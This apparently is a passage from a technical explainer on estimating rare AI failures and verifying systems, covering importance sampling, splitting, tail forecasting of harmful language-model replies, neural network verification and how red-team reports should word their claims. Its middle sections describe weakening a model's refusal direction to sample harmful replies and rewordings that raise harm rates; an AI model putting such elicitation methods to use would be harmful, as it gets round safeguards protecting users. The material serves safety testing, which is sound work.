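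The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from $Q$, so the tester can estimate it from $N$ such runs:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

The ratio $P/Q$ is the run's weight. If the proposal produces a violation 1,000 times as often as the original system, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a violation. The estimate is correct on average as long as $Q$ can produce every violation that $P$ can. For a language model, the tester can calculate both probabilities exactly, because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

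Suppose an agent emails a customer's file to the wrong address in 1 run out of 10,000 and deletes the file in 4 out of 10,000. The true violation rate is 0.05%, and a test of 1,000 ordinary runs has a 61% chance of finding no violations. The table compares two proposals, with each kind of violation treated as a single outcome.

| Violation | Original probability | Good proposal | Weight | Bad proposal | Weight |
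|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong address | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Deletion | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 40 |

With the good proposal, 1,000 runs contain about 500 violations. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is $500 \times 0.001 / 1{,}000 = 0.05\%$, with a standard error of about 3% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need about two million runs to be as precise.

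### A proposal that misses one kind of failure

The bad proposal also produces a violation in half of its runs, but almost all of these violations are misdirected emails. A tester might build such a proposal from examples of that one fault. A test of 1,000 runs has a 99% chance of containing no deletions. Without any, the estimate is near 0.01%, a fifth of the true rate, and its 95% confidence interval extends only about 6% of the estimate in either direction.

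In the other 1% of tests, a deletion appears, and its weight of 40 raises the estimate to about 4%, 80 times the true rate. These rare overestimates balance the underestimates, so the method is correct on average, but a tester who runs it once will usually underestimate the rate.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts:

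$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right].$$

Here $r$ is the probability that a run from the proposal is a violation. $D$ is the chi-square divergence, which measures how far the proposal distorts the mix of violations and is zero if the proposal keeps the original proportions. Both proposals in the example have $r \approx 0.5$, but $D$ is zero for the good one and about 32,000 for the bad one. The true standard error of the bad proposal is therefore eight times the violation rate, although the tester would usually calculate from the sample that it is only 3% of that rate.

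Testers often look for this problem by checking how unequal the weights are, since a few large weights signal an unstable estimate. In the bad example, every violation in a typical sample has the same weight, so the check misses the problem. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths".

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate how often language models give harmful replies. They first sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models trained to refuse them. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply.

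| Model | One reply, always picking the likeliest token | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model scored the replies, and part of the increase may be false alarms, which become more likely as the number of replies grows.

Brute-force sampling at this scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues built a proposal distribution for each model by weakening the model's tendency to refuse. They took the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones, then partly removed that component from its activity while it wrote its reply.

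The altered model must still resemble the original, because small differences in token probabilities multiply over a long reply. If the original gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. Angell and colleagues therefore blended the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and switched to the original model after a set number of tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests and used the same proposal for every request.

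With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many. The comparison leaves out requests that produced no harmful reply in the 10,000 ordinary samples, so it is least reliable for the rarest failures. A request with a true rate of 1 in 50,000 has only an 18% chance of being included. If it is included, its reference value is at least 1 in 10,000, or at least five times the true rate.

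The method also produces estimates too low for ordinary testing to check. For one request to Phi-4, it estimated the probability of a harmful reply at 5 in a trillion. An estimate this low may mean that the proposal produced only harmful replies that Phi-4 would almost never write and missed more likely ones.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) retested the method on Llama-3.1-8B while developing a competing one. With 1,024 samples, the retested method's average estimates for three categories of harm were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. A single ordinary sample of that size would typically be off by about 19%, 16% and 62%. But in two of the three categories, the proposal produced harmful replies less often than the original model did. The retest is therefore better evidence of how the method performs with a badly tuned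 proposal than of how it performs at its best.

In their other experiment, they tuned Angell and colleagues' method to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text above a high toxicity threshold, and the estimate was within 3% of the reference. They then broadened the definition of harm by lowering the threshold, and reused the same samples. The new estimate was 58% too low, because the proposal had concentrated on the most toxic stories and rarely produced the milder ones that now counted.

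### Tests with known answers

To measure these estimators' accuracy, researchers need rare events whose probabilities they can establish in another way. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind. They drew random prompts from eight artificial distributions, including one of Python code strings, and asked how often a small model's most likely next token would be a particular rare one. The model always output its most likely token, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

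The true probabilities of the target token, between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, were established by running about 4.3 billion prompts per model and prompt distribution. Each estimator could run the model only about 65,000 times. Two estimators used importance sampling, guided by the model's gradients towards prompts that favoured the target token. Two others fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores and calculated how much of it lay in the region that produces the target. Importance sampling was more accurate than fitting a distribution, and both beat ordinary sampling.

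The comparison makes the methods look more usable than they were. The methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the outputs with a curve fitted to the true answers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester doesn't have those answers.

Importance sampling also fails if nobody can find a violation to sample. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a code that is practically impossible to reverse. No search will find an input that produces a chosen code, so importance sampling returns zero. Yet the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. ARC therefore remains interested in methods based on a model's internals, even though they did worse in the test.

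Yang and colleagues tested longer outputs on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. Most of their events were the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the text, so they could check the probabilities using ordinary runs. At each step of a run, they recorded the probability that the target token would come next, and they summed these probabilities until the token appeared. The expected value of this sum is exactly the probability of the event, so every run contributes to the estimate, even if the token never appears.

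The proposal distribution is the model itself, retrained to make the event common but penalised for drifting too far from the original. For events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 16.

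A single token is an unusually easy target because the tester can use the model's probabilities to see, at every step, how close the model is to producing it. For an event like "the agent deletes important data", the tester has to invent a signal that measures this closeness. If the signal doesn't cover one way of deleting the data, the training won't make that way more common, and Yang and colleagues note that their penalty can't correct this.

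In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model trained to write simple children's stories would write one that was very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cut a story at a random point and had the model write a new ending. It was more likely to keep the new version if it was harder to read. By varying the strength of this preference for harder stories and reweighting the results, they estimated probabilities far lower than they could measure from 4.2 million ordinary stories. Doubling the number of steps changed some of the most extreme estimates by almost their full value, so they trust those estimates only to the right order of magnitude.

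The hardest stories were often one syllable repeated dozens of times rather than sophisticated prose. A tester who had read only moderately difficult stories would probably not have predicted this. The method can also miss rare events. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with known probabilities, it found none rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a score $s$ that rises as a run approaches a violation, and a series of levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, where reaching $L_K$ is the violation. The probability of a violation is then

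$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}),$$

with $L_0$ low enough that every run passes it. For two aircraft on converging paths, the levels could be five ever smaller distances. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Simulate 1,000 encounters and record the share that reach the first level.
2. Discard the rest, and copy the successful runs from the point where they reached the level until there are 1,000 again.
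3. Continue the copies with fresh random disturbances, and record the share that reach the next level.
4. Repeat up to the last level and multiply the shares.

If each share is 10%, the estimated probability is 1 in 100,000. Under ideal conditions, these 5,000 partial runs give a standard error of about 21% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.2 million complete runs for the same precision.

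Liu, Didier and colleagues adapt the idea to text. Their program pauses the model partway through writing many replies, groups the unfinished replies, and makes more copies in the smaller groups. It adjusts the replies' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is correct on average however the program forms the groups, but a poor grouping makes single estimates useless. In a test on generating a toxic story, which had a probability of about 1 in 80,000, random groups gave an estimate of zero 91% of the time. The best grouping, which used the model's internal activity early in the story and the toxicity score later, needed a little under half as many samples as ordinary sampling.

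Splitting can't help if nothing changes on the way to a violation, as in the earlier example of the secret six-digit code. It can also discard dangerous runs if they look safe at first.

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's internal activations instead of its prompts. They replace the true distribution of activations with a fitted one, so any error in the fit carries over to the estimate. They find that if overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, their method outperforms Wu and Hilton's best activation-based method on two of three small models and nearly ties on the third. If underestimates are much worse, the older method can do better, because it tends to estimate too high.

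### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

The methods above look for rare violations directly. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead forecast what will happen over many more queries than a tester can try. They start from a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that a randomly sampled reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that each got a harmless reply when tested can have very different elicitation probabilities, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion.

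The method has four steps:

1. Draw $m$ test queries and measure the elicitation probability $e$ of each. The tester can sample many replies and count the violations. If the behaviour is a single fixed text, the tester can calculate its probability directly from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each probability to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln e)$. A probability of 1 in a million becomes −2.63, 1 in 10,000 becomes −2.22, and one half becomes 0.37.
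3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, let $S(\psi)$ be the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit the straight line $\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative.
4. Among $n$ queries in deployment, the highest score should be near the level that a share $1/n$ of queries reach. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives the forecast

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad e_n = \exp\!\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right).$$

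In the last formula, the $e$ inside the brackets is the base of natural logarithms.

Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 1 in a million for the top 1% of queries and 1 in 10,000 for the top 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies $-\ln e$ by two thirds.

| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
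| 100,000 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the line gave 1 in 1,000 for the top 0.1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 18% instead of 1.7%. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that because the forecast relies on ten scores, it depends on which queries happen to be in the test.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in random samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum approaches one of three families as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, for which the logarithm of $S$ is nearly a straight line at high scores. They base this partly on an analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. If the scores belong to one of the other families, the line bends, and the error grows the further the forecast extends.

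### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous subjects. They used 100 to 1,000 of them to represent testing and 10,000 to 90,000 others to represent deployment. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that $-\ln e$ has a log-normal distribution. This makes the forecast for extreme queries depend largely on ordinary ones. Errors in the table are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

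| Measure | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the riskiest query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts for the riskiest query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for how often queries exceed a set risk (1,000 test queries) | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Average error for the chance of any violation (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Overall, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within one order of magnitude of the true value, and the share was 86% for forecasts from 900 test queries to 90,000. An order of magnitude is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 in 1,000 counts as a success when the true value is 1 in 100. If the 72% and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude describe the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A developer who relied on the method would get a forecast that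 is too low about a third of the time.

In most of these tests, the behaviour was one fixed sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. A model can give the same information in many other ways, so this probability can be far below the true risk. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling 100 to 500 replies per query and counting a reply as harmful if it contained a certain keyword. The average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude.

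Repeated sampling is limited when violations are very rare, because a query with no harmful replies has an estimated elicitation probability of zero and no usable score. The fit needs at least ten queries that produced a violation, and a completely clean test provides none. Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues propose, can supply the missing probabilities. They estimated the risk of 7,725 rewordings of their harmful requests and used 30% of them to predict the highest risk among the rest, with good agreement. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes the prediction easier.

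Rewording a request can make a harmful reply much more likely. In 100 tries per request, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful reply to 5% of a set of original requests. This rose to 31% when Angell and colleagues used the rewording of each request with the highest estimated risk.

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which the experiments ensured by design. Real attackers change their queries when old ones stop working, and a change in the distribution can make the forecast irrelevant, as in the earlier Portuguese example. The forecasts in the experiments also extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test, while going from a thousand queries to a billion requires six.

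Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates the risk of extrapolation. In summer, many lakes have a warm upper layer of nearly constant temperature, below which the water suddenly gets much colder, and measurements from the upper layer alone would not reveal the change.

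### Estimates and bounds

The rule of three holds for any kind of violation, given its usual assumptions about the trials and the scorer. The methods in this section can give far lower estimates of the failure rate because they also make assumptions about violations that nobody has observed.

Importance sampling provides one firm bound, a lower bound on the true violation rate. Each harmful reply in the sample has a known probability under the original model, so the tester can add up the probabilities of the distinct harmful replies. The true rate can't be lower than this sum, provided the scorer judged those replies correctly. It may be much higher, because the sum leaves out every harmful reply that the proposal didn't produce.

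To get an upper bound even if the proposal is bad, a tester could draw each run from the original system with probability one half and from the proposal otherwise, so that no weight exceeds 2. But if the proposal never produces a certain kind of violation, only runs from the original system can reveal it. A test of 1,000 runs includes about 500 of these. If none of them shows that kind of violation, the 95% upper limit on its rate is 0.6%, the same as in an ordinary test of 500 runs.

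Angell and colleagues blend token by token, which doesn't limit the weights in this way. Every reply remains possible, but if half of each token's probability comes from the original model, a 100-token reply can still have a weight as high as $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A violation with such a weight would almost never appear in the sample.

Extrapolation can fail even when the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always makes the model misbehave, and the other queries follow the line in the example above. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such phrase. The ten highest scores then fit the line well, and the forecast is that the riskiest of 100,000 queries has a 1.7% chance of causing a violation. But there is an 86% chance that at least one of those queries contains the phrase and is certain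 to cause a violation. A confidence interval around the line wouldn't reveal the problem, because it reflects only the scatter of the ten scores.

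## Assumptions that turn samples into a proof

Some assumptions about a system are strong enough to give a proof, unlike those behind extrapolated failure rates. If runs that start close together stay within a known distance of each other, a single run can be used to bound where all runs starting near it can go. A finite number of runs can then cover infinitely many starting points.

### Thirty runs that prove a limit

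The system $x' = x^2$, with starts in $[1, 3]$ and $T = 0.32$, never exceeds 75, but the outer bound of 90 in the first section was too loose to prove that it stays below 80. Differentiating the formula for the endpoint gives its sensitivity to the start:

$$\frac{1}{(1 - 0.32\,x(0))^2}.$$

This is largest at $x(0) = 3$, where it equals $1/0.04^2 = 625$. Two starts a distance $h$ apart therefore have endpoints at most $625h$ apart, and the proof needs only 30 runs:

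1. Divide $[1, 3]$ into 30 equal intervals and start a run from the midpoint of each. Every allowed start is then within $1/30$ of a midpoint.
2. The endpoint from any start is within $625/30 \approx 20.8$ of the endpoint from the nearest midpoint.
3. The highest midpoint, about 2.967, leads to about 58.6, so no start leads above $58.6 + 20.8 = 79.4$.
4. The state only ever rises, so no run is higher before $T$ than at $T$. The system stays below 80.

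Without the sensitivity bound, no number of runs would prove this, because another system could match every recorded run and still reach 1,000 from a starting point between two of those tested. Anyone who has the formula can read off the maximum directly, but programs can also bound the sensitivity of systems whose equations nobody can solve.

The same runs supply both an inner and an outer approximation, and the true maximum lies between the two.

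| Evenly spaced runs | Highest endpoint seen | Proven upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.3 | 102.8 |
| 30 | 58.6 | 79.4 |
| 100 | 69.2 | 75.5 |
| 1,000 | 74.4 | 75.005 |

If the specification forbids values above 70, the first three tests are inconclusive and the fourth finds a violation. If it forbids values above 75, the system is safe, but this method can't prove it, because the upper limit stays slightly above 75 no matter how many runs the tester adds.

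With a sensitivity bound, a tester can also guarantee how much of the reachable set an inner approximation fills. In *Sampling-Based Approximation Algorithms for Reachability Analysis with Provable Guarantees*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2018) calculate how closely to space the starts so that the states reachable from them make up, say, 99% of the true set's volume. Their method assumes that the tester can compute everything reachable from each chosen start under all inputs. Even with this guarantee, the approximation can still miss small regions, such as the thin spike in the earlier example, which made up only 0.1% of the area.

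### Discrepancy functions

A discrepancy function gives an upper limit on the distance between two runs at each moment, and the limit shrinks to zero as their starts come together. Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017), in *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, describe how the verification program C2E2 uses one:

1. Cover the starting set with balls and simulate a run from the centre of each.
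2. Widen each simulated run by the discrepancy, which gives a tube that contains every run from that ball.
3. If the tube misses the unsafe set, the ball is safe and needs no more work.
4. If a stretch of the tube lies entirely inside the unsafe set, report a violation.
5. Otherwise, replace the ball with smaller ones and repeat. If every ball turns out to be safe, so is the system.

It is hard to find a discrepancy function that isn't too conservative. The simplest choice multiplies the initial distance by $e^{Lt}$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. For $x' = x^2$ with $x$ between 1 and 80, $L = 160$, so the factor at $T = 0.32$ is about $10^{22}$ instead of 625, and the proof would need more than $10^{21}$ runs.

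This bound is so poor because it assumes that neighbouring runs always separate at the fastest possible rate. For $x' = x^2$, the rate is $2x$, which is 6 at the start of the run from 3 and reaches 150 only at the end. In *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, Fan and Mitra (2015) therefore calculate a separate rate for each short time step. Their program first uses $L$ to find a rough region that the neighbouring runs can't leave during the step. It then uses the derivatives of the dynamics to bound the fastest separation in that region, and carries the result forward to the next step.

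Local bounds like these also reduce the number of runs needed where the system is insensitive. In the example, the tester can start with the whole interval $[1, 3]$, use the largest sensitivity within each piece, and halve only the pieces that fail the check. This proves the limit of 80 with 11 runs instead of 30 evenly spaced ones.

The bound on how far runs can separate also depends on the choice of coordinates. Fan and Mitra give the example of an oscillator in which the distance between two runs never grows by more than a factor of $\sqrt{3}$. In the original coordinates, their method gives a bound that grows as $e^t$, which is a factor of about 22,000 after ten seconds. After a change of coordinates, it gives the factor of $\sqrt{3}$.

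With this improvement, Fan and Mitra's program proved a safety limit for the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test problem, with 9 simulations in 0.4 seconds. Flow*, which propagates whole sets of states instead of single runs, took 11 seconds. For a linear helicopter model with 28 state variables, Fan and Mitra's program needed 585 simulations and 68 seconds, while Flow* had not finished after 30 minutes. The comparison slightly favours Fan and Mitra's program, since its users had to supply derivatives that Flow* doesn't need. The program also treated the error tolerance of Matlab's differential equation solver as a guaranteed error bound, so its proofs are valid only if the solver's actual error stays within that tolerance.

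The number of runs depends heavily on the safety margin. Fan and Mitra varied the forbidden angle of a robot arm while keeping its starting set the same:

| Forbidden angle | Result | Simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | Safe | 5 |
| Above 2.5 | Safe | 9 |
| Above 2.17 | Safe | 29 |
| Above 2.15 | Safe | 161 |
| Above 2.14 | Unsafe | 45 |
| Above 2.1 | Unsafe | 1 |

The size of the starting set has a similar effect. For a model of a fixed-wing drone, one simulation was enough when the starting set had a diameter of 20, but a diameter of 40 took 257 and a diameter of 50 took 24,001.

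Inputs during the run make the problem harder. *Verifying nonlinear analog and mixed-signal circuits with inputs* (2018) warns that an overly conservative discrepancy function can cause repeated refinement without a decision. Treating the input signals as extra state variables makes the functions too conservative. Fan and Mitra instead add to the discrepancy function a separate term that grows with the accumulated difference between two input signals.

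### Learning the sensitivity from samples

These calculations need the system's equations, which engineers often don't have. A car's software may mix code, lookup tables and learned components that they can run but not analyse. *DRYVR* (Fan, Qi and colleagues, 2017) therefore estimates the discrepancy from simulations. It assumes that distances grow by at most a factor of $Ke^{\gamma t}$. On a logarithmic scale this bound is a straight line, so it fits a low line above all the sampled separations.

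DryVR took 217 seconds on a laptop to verify that a simulated engine controller keeps the ratio of air to fuel within its required range. Fan, Qi and Mitra also applied it to two cars travelling at 30 metres per second when the front one brakes. They divided the possible gaps between the cars and reaction times into 170 combinations. For each, DryVR either found that the cars could not collide or calculated an upper limit on the impact speed. The limit was 17.5 metres per second for a gap of 40 to 41 metres and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds.

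Each of these results is a proof only if the learned discrepancy holds for every pair of runs, and samples can't establish that. The theorem behind DryVR guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the sampled distribution breaks the learned limit if the program draws at least $\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$ samples. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\delta = 5\%$, that is 300 samples. Even this is too few, because the proof is valid only for a line chosen before the samples are drawn, and this line is fitted to them. The standard theorem for fitting two numbers to data requires 473 samples.

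In the experiments, functions learned from more than 20 runs held for over 99.9% of the points in new test runs. That is a good result for an estimate, but the exceptions may occur in the runs that lead to a violation.

Suppose a tester doesn't know that the maximum sensitivity of $x' = x^2$ is 625 and estimates it from the same 30 evenly spaced runs. The steepest slope between neighbouring endpoints is about 274, so the tester adds $274/30 \approx 9.1$ to the highest endpoint and gets an upper limit of 67.7. This appears to prove that the system never exceeds 70, but it reaches 75. The estimate is too low because the sensitivity is greatest near 3, beyond the last midpoint. The tester has no more reason to assume that the samples include the steepest slope than that they include the highest endpoint.

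### Checking every case

Trying every input, the exception to Dijkstra's rule in the first section, needs no sensitivity bound. For the language model discussed there, with its vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a test rig that handles 1,000 messages per second would need the following times:

| Message length | Possible messages | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 29 days |
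| 3 tokens | 125 trillion | 4,000 years |

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) states that a verifier that can only submit inputs and read outputs needs, in the worst case, a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs.

An exhaustive check can take far fewer tests when the tester knows the system's internal states. Suppose a ticket machine has 1,000 internal states and ten buttons. A program that can set the machine to any state can cover button sequences of every length by checking only 10,000 combinations of state and button. This works because different sequences keep leading back to the same states. But two conversations that differ never reach the same state later, because the state is the whole transcript.

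### Propagating sets through a neural network

A program can bound a neural network's output by passing a whole set of inputs through the layers. The simplest version tracks an interval for each neuron. The result is an outer approximation, and it can raise false alarms because the intervals don't record how neurons depend on each other.

For example, a network might have one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons that both output $x$. The final output is the first neuron minus the second, which is always zero. Interval arithmetic tracks only each neuron's range, from 0 to 1, so it bounds the output between −1 and 1. If the specification forbids outputs above 0.6, the check raises a false alarm. Splitting the input range at 0.5 fixes this, because the output bounds for each half are −0.5 and 0.5.

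Verification programs combine such splitting with shapes that give tighter bounds than intervals. Some use zonotopes, which preserve the dependence of both neurons on the same $x$ and so give exactly zero here. Others bound each output between two linear functions of the inputs. Many also search for a violating input first.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how well programs that verify neural networks now perform. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

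The problems are narrow compared with the question of whether a chatbot is safe. The problems for ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, are among the broadest. Each network has only five inputs and 300 neurons, so a program can check large ranges of flight situations. Most image problems concern only whether a tiny change to one particular picture can alter its classification.

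The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems ranged from changing a single pixel value to slightly changing all 150,528. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 across the main track's 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points. The other 23 benchmarks could account for at most 2,300 of those points, so it must have settled at least some of the VGG-16 problems, by proof or counterexample.

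Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to verify. The competition's benchmark for small vision transformers uses two models with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers. Its designers kept the models shallow and narrow and replaced one standard component to make verification easier. The property to verify is that a picture keeps its label when no colour value changes by more than 1/255 of its range.

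One benchmark, safeNLP, concerns language and includes a classifier meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. The verifier takes the smallest box containing the lists for a sentence and some automatically generated rewordings, then tries to prove that the network gives every point in the box the right label. A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but a user's own rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

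A verifier can also be wrong. The organisers recorded results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample: 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. To catch unsound proofs, one benchmark contains violations that its designers hid from standard search methods. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require each verifier to output a proof that others can check.

One entrant, SobolBox, reports a network as safe when the outputs found by sampling and optimisation stay within the limit. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound" because they rest on an inner approximation. SobolBox gave this verdict 204 times, and the organisers counted only two of its results of any kind as incorrect. But the organisers usually had no way to notice a wrong "safe" verdict unless another program found a counterexample.

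### Why language models are harder

The 30-run proof relied on starting points having close neighbours that behave alike. Text has no equally natural measure of closeness. Adding the word "not" changes one token and can reverse a request. Even if changing one token counts as a small step, a 100-token prompt has about 5 million neighbours at that distance. A model with a backdoor changes its behaviour when a short trigger appears, so any correct sensitivity bound for it must allow for that jump.

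Inside the model, tokens become vectors of numbers, and the distance between vectors is well defined. A verifier could prove that small changes to these vectors have little effect on the output. But if the verifier can cover only a small region, that region may contain no prompt other than the original, and the proof would then not apply to anything else users might type.

Sensitivity bounds also multiply from layer to layer. If each of 32 layers could at most double a difference, the bound for the whole model would be a factor of about 4 billion, even if no real input caused growth near that size. Developers can train a network to be less sensitive, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this lowers accuracy and yields guarantees too weak to justify the loss. In the competition, for example, an image classifier trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 classified 84% of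 ordinary test pictures correctly, and verification confirmed 66% as both correct and robust. For the same design trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

*BlockCert* (2025) certified local sensitivity bounds for selected parts of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, but could not prove useful bounds for whole transformer blocks over all inputs. It therefore assumes the whole-block bounds and estimates other errors from a set of test prompts, and it states that it gives no formal guarantee for every input. Ladner and colleagues cite a newer method aimed at large GPT models, so the limits on model size may change, but verifying a larger model would still require a property that is meaningful for real text.

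### A bound for one attention layer

To prove the first section's outer bound for self-attention, Bhargava and colleagues split the input into fixed tokens, such as an operator's instructions, and $k$ tokens that the user controls. The layer's output at each token is a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens.

For the output at a single fixed token, the argument is short:

1. Let $y$ be the output if only the fixed tokens were present, and $g$ their total weight before averaging. Let $y_\perp$ be the part of $y$ at right angles to the output the user wants.
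2. To get the desired output, the user's tokens must cancel $g\,y_\perp$ exactly.
3. Each user token has a weight of at most $e^\alpha$ and contributes a vector of length at most $V$. Together, $k$ tokens can cancel at most $k e^\alpha V$.
4. The desired output is therefore unreachable if

$$\lVert y_\perp \rVert > \frac{k\,e^{\alpha}\,V}{g}.$$

Here $\alpha = \sigma_q \sigma_k M_u M_x / \sqrt{d_k}$, where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_k$ are the largest factors by which the layer's query and key weight matrices can stretch a vector. $M_u$ and $M_x$ are the lengths of the longest user and fixed token vectors, and $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors.

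Unlike a failed search, this rules out every prompt of $k$ tokens within the length limit, including untried ones. The right-hand side grows in proportion to $k$, so fewer outputs are provably unreachable with longer prompts.

Whether the bound is useful depends mostly on $\alpha$. Suppose no contributed vector is longer than 1, $g = 100$, and $y_\perp$ has length 0.5. If $\alpha = 2$, each user token can cancel at most 0.074, so no prompt of six tokens or fewer can produce the desired output. If $\alpha = 10$, the limit for a single token is 220, and the theorem rules out nothing because $y_\perp$ can't be longer than 1.

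The theorem covers one attention layer, while a language model stacks many with other components in between. Bhargava and colleagues list extending the theorem to complete transformer blocks as an open problem.

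## What a red-team report may claim

Nobody has a proof of this kind for a complete language model, so developers judge their models largely by testing them. They often sum up the results in a sentence such as "red teaming found no serious failures". Even if that is true, readers can't tell which system the red team attacked, how hard it tried, or what it would have counted as serious.

### Rewriting the sentence

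The booking assistant from the first section must not give one passenger's details to another. Suppose an airline hires a red team to attack it, and the team reports no serious failures. The team can take six steps to turn that result into a claim the evidence supports. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. Define the failure. "Serious" becomes "the assistant reveals another passenger's passport number or itinerary". In three conversations, the assistant confirmed that a named person was on a certain flight. The definition excludes these, but the report should mention them, because a stalker may need nothing more. The airline should also settle the definition before the test. Otherwise it can always draw the line just above the worst thing it found.
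2. Name the system. The team attacked version 4.2, with the instructions and output filter that customers get. Such details can matter a great deal. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the bare model gave harmful replies to 5.3% of a set of harmful requests, but to only 0.5% with the instructions it has on Anthropic's website.
3. Describe the testers and their inputs. Eight contractors with experience of attacking chatbots spent ten hours each. They wrote in English, in conversations of up to 20 turns.
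4. Choose the trial unit. The contractors sent 12,000 messages, and counting each as a trial would put the upper limit on the violation rate at 0.025%. But they used what they learned from one message to write the next, so there were only eight trials, one per contractor. After eight failures, the chance that a ninth contractor would succeed could still be as high as 31%.
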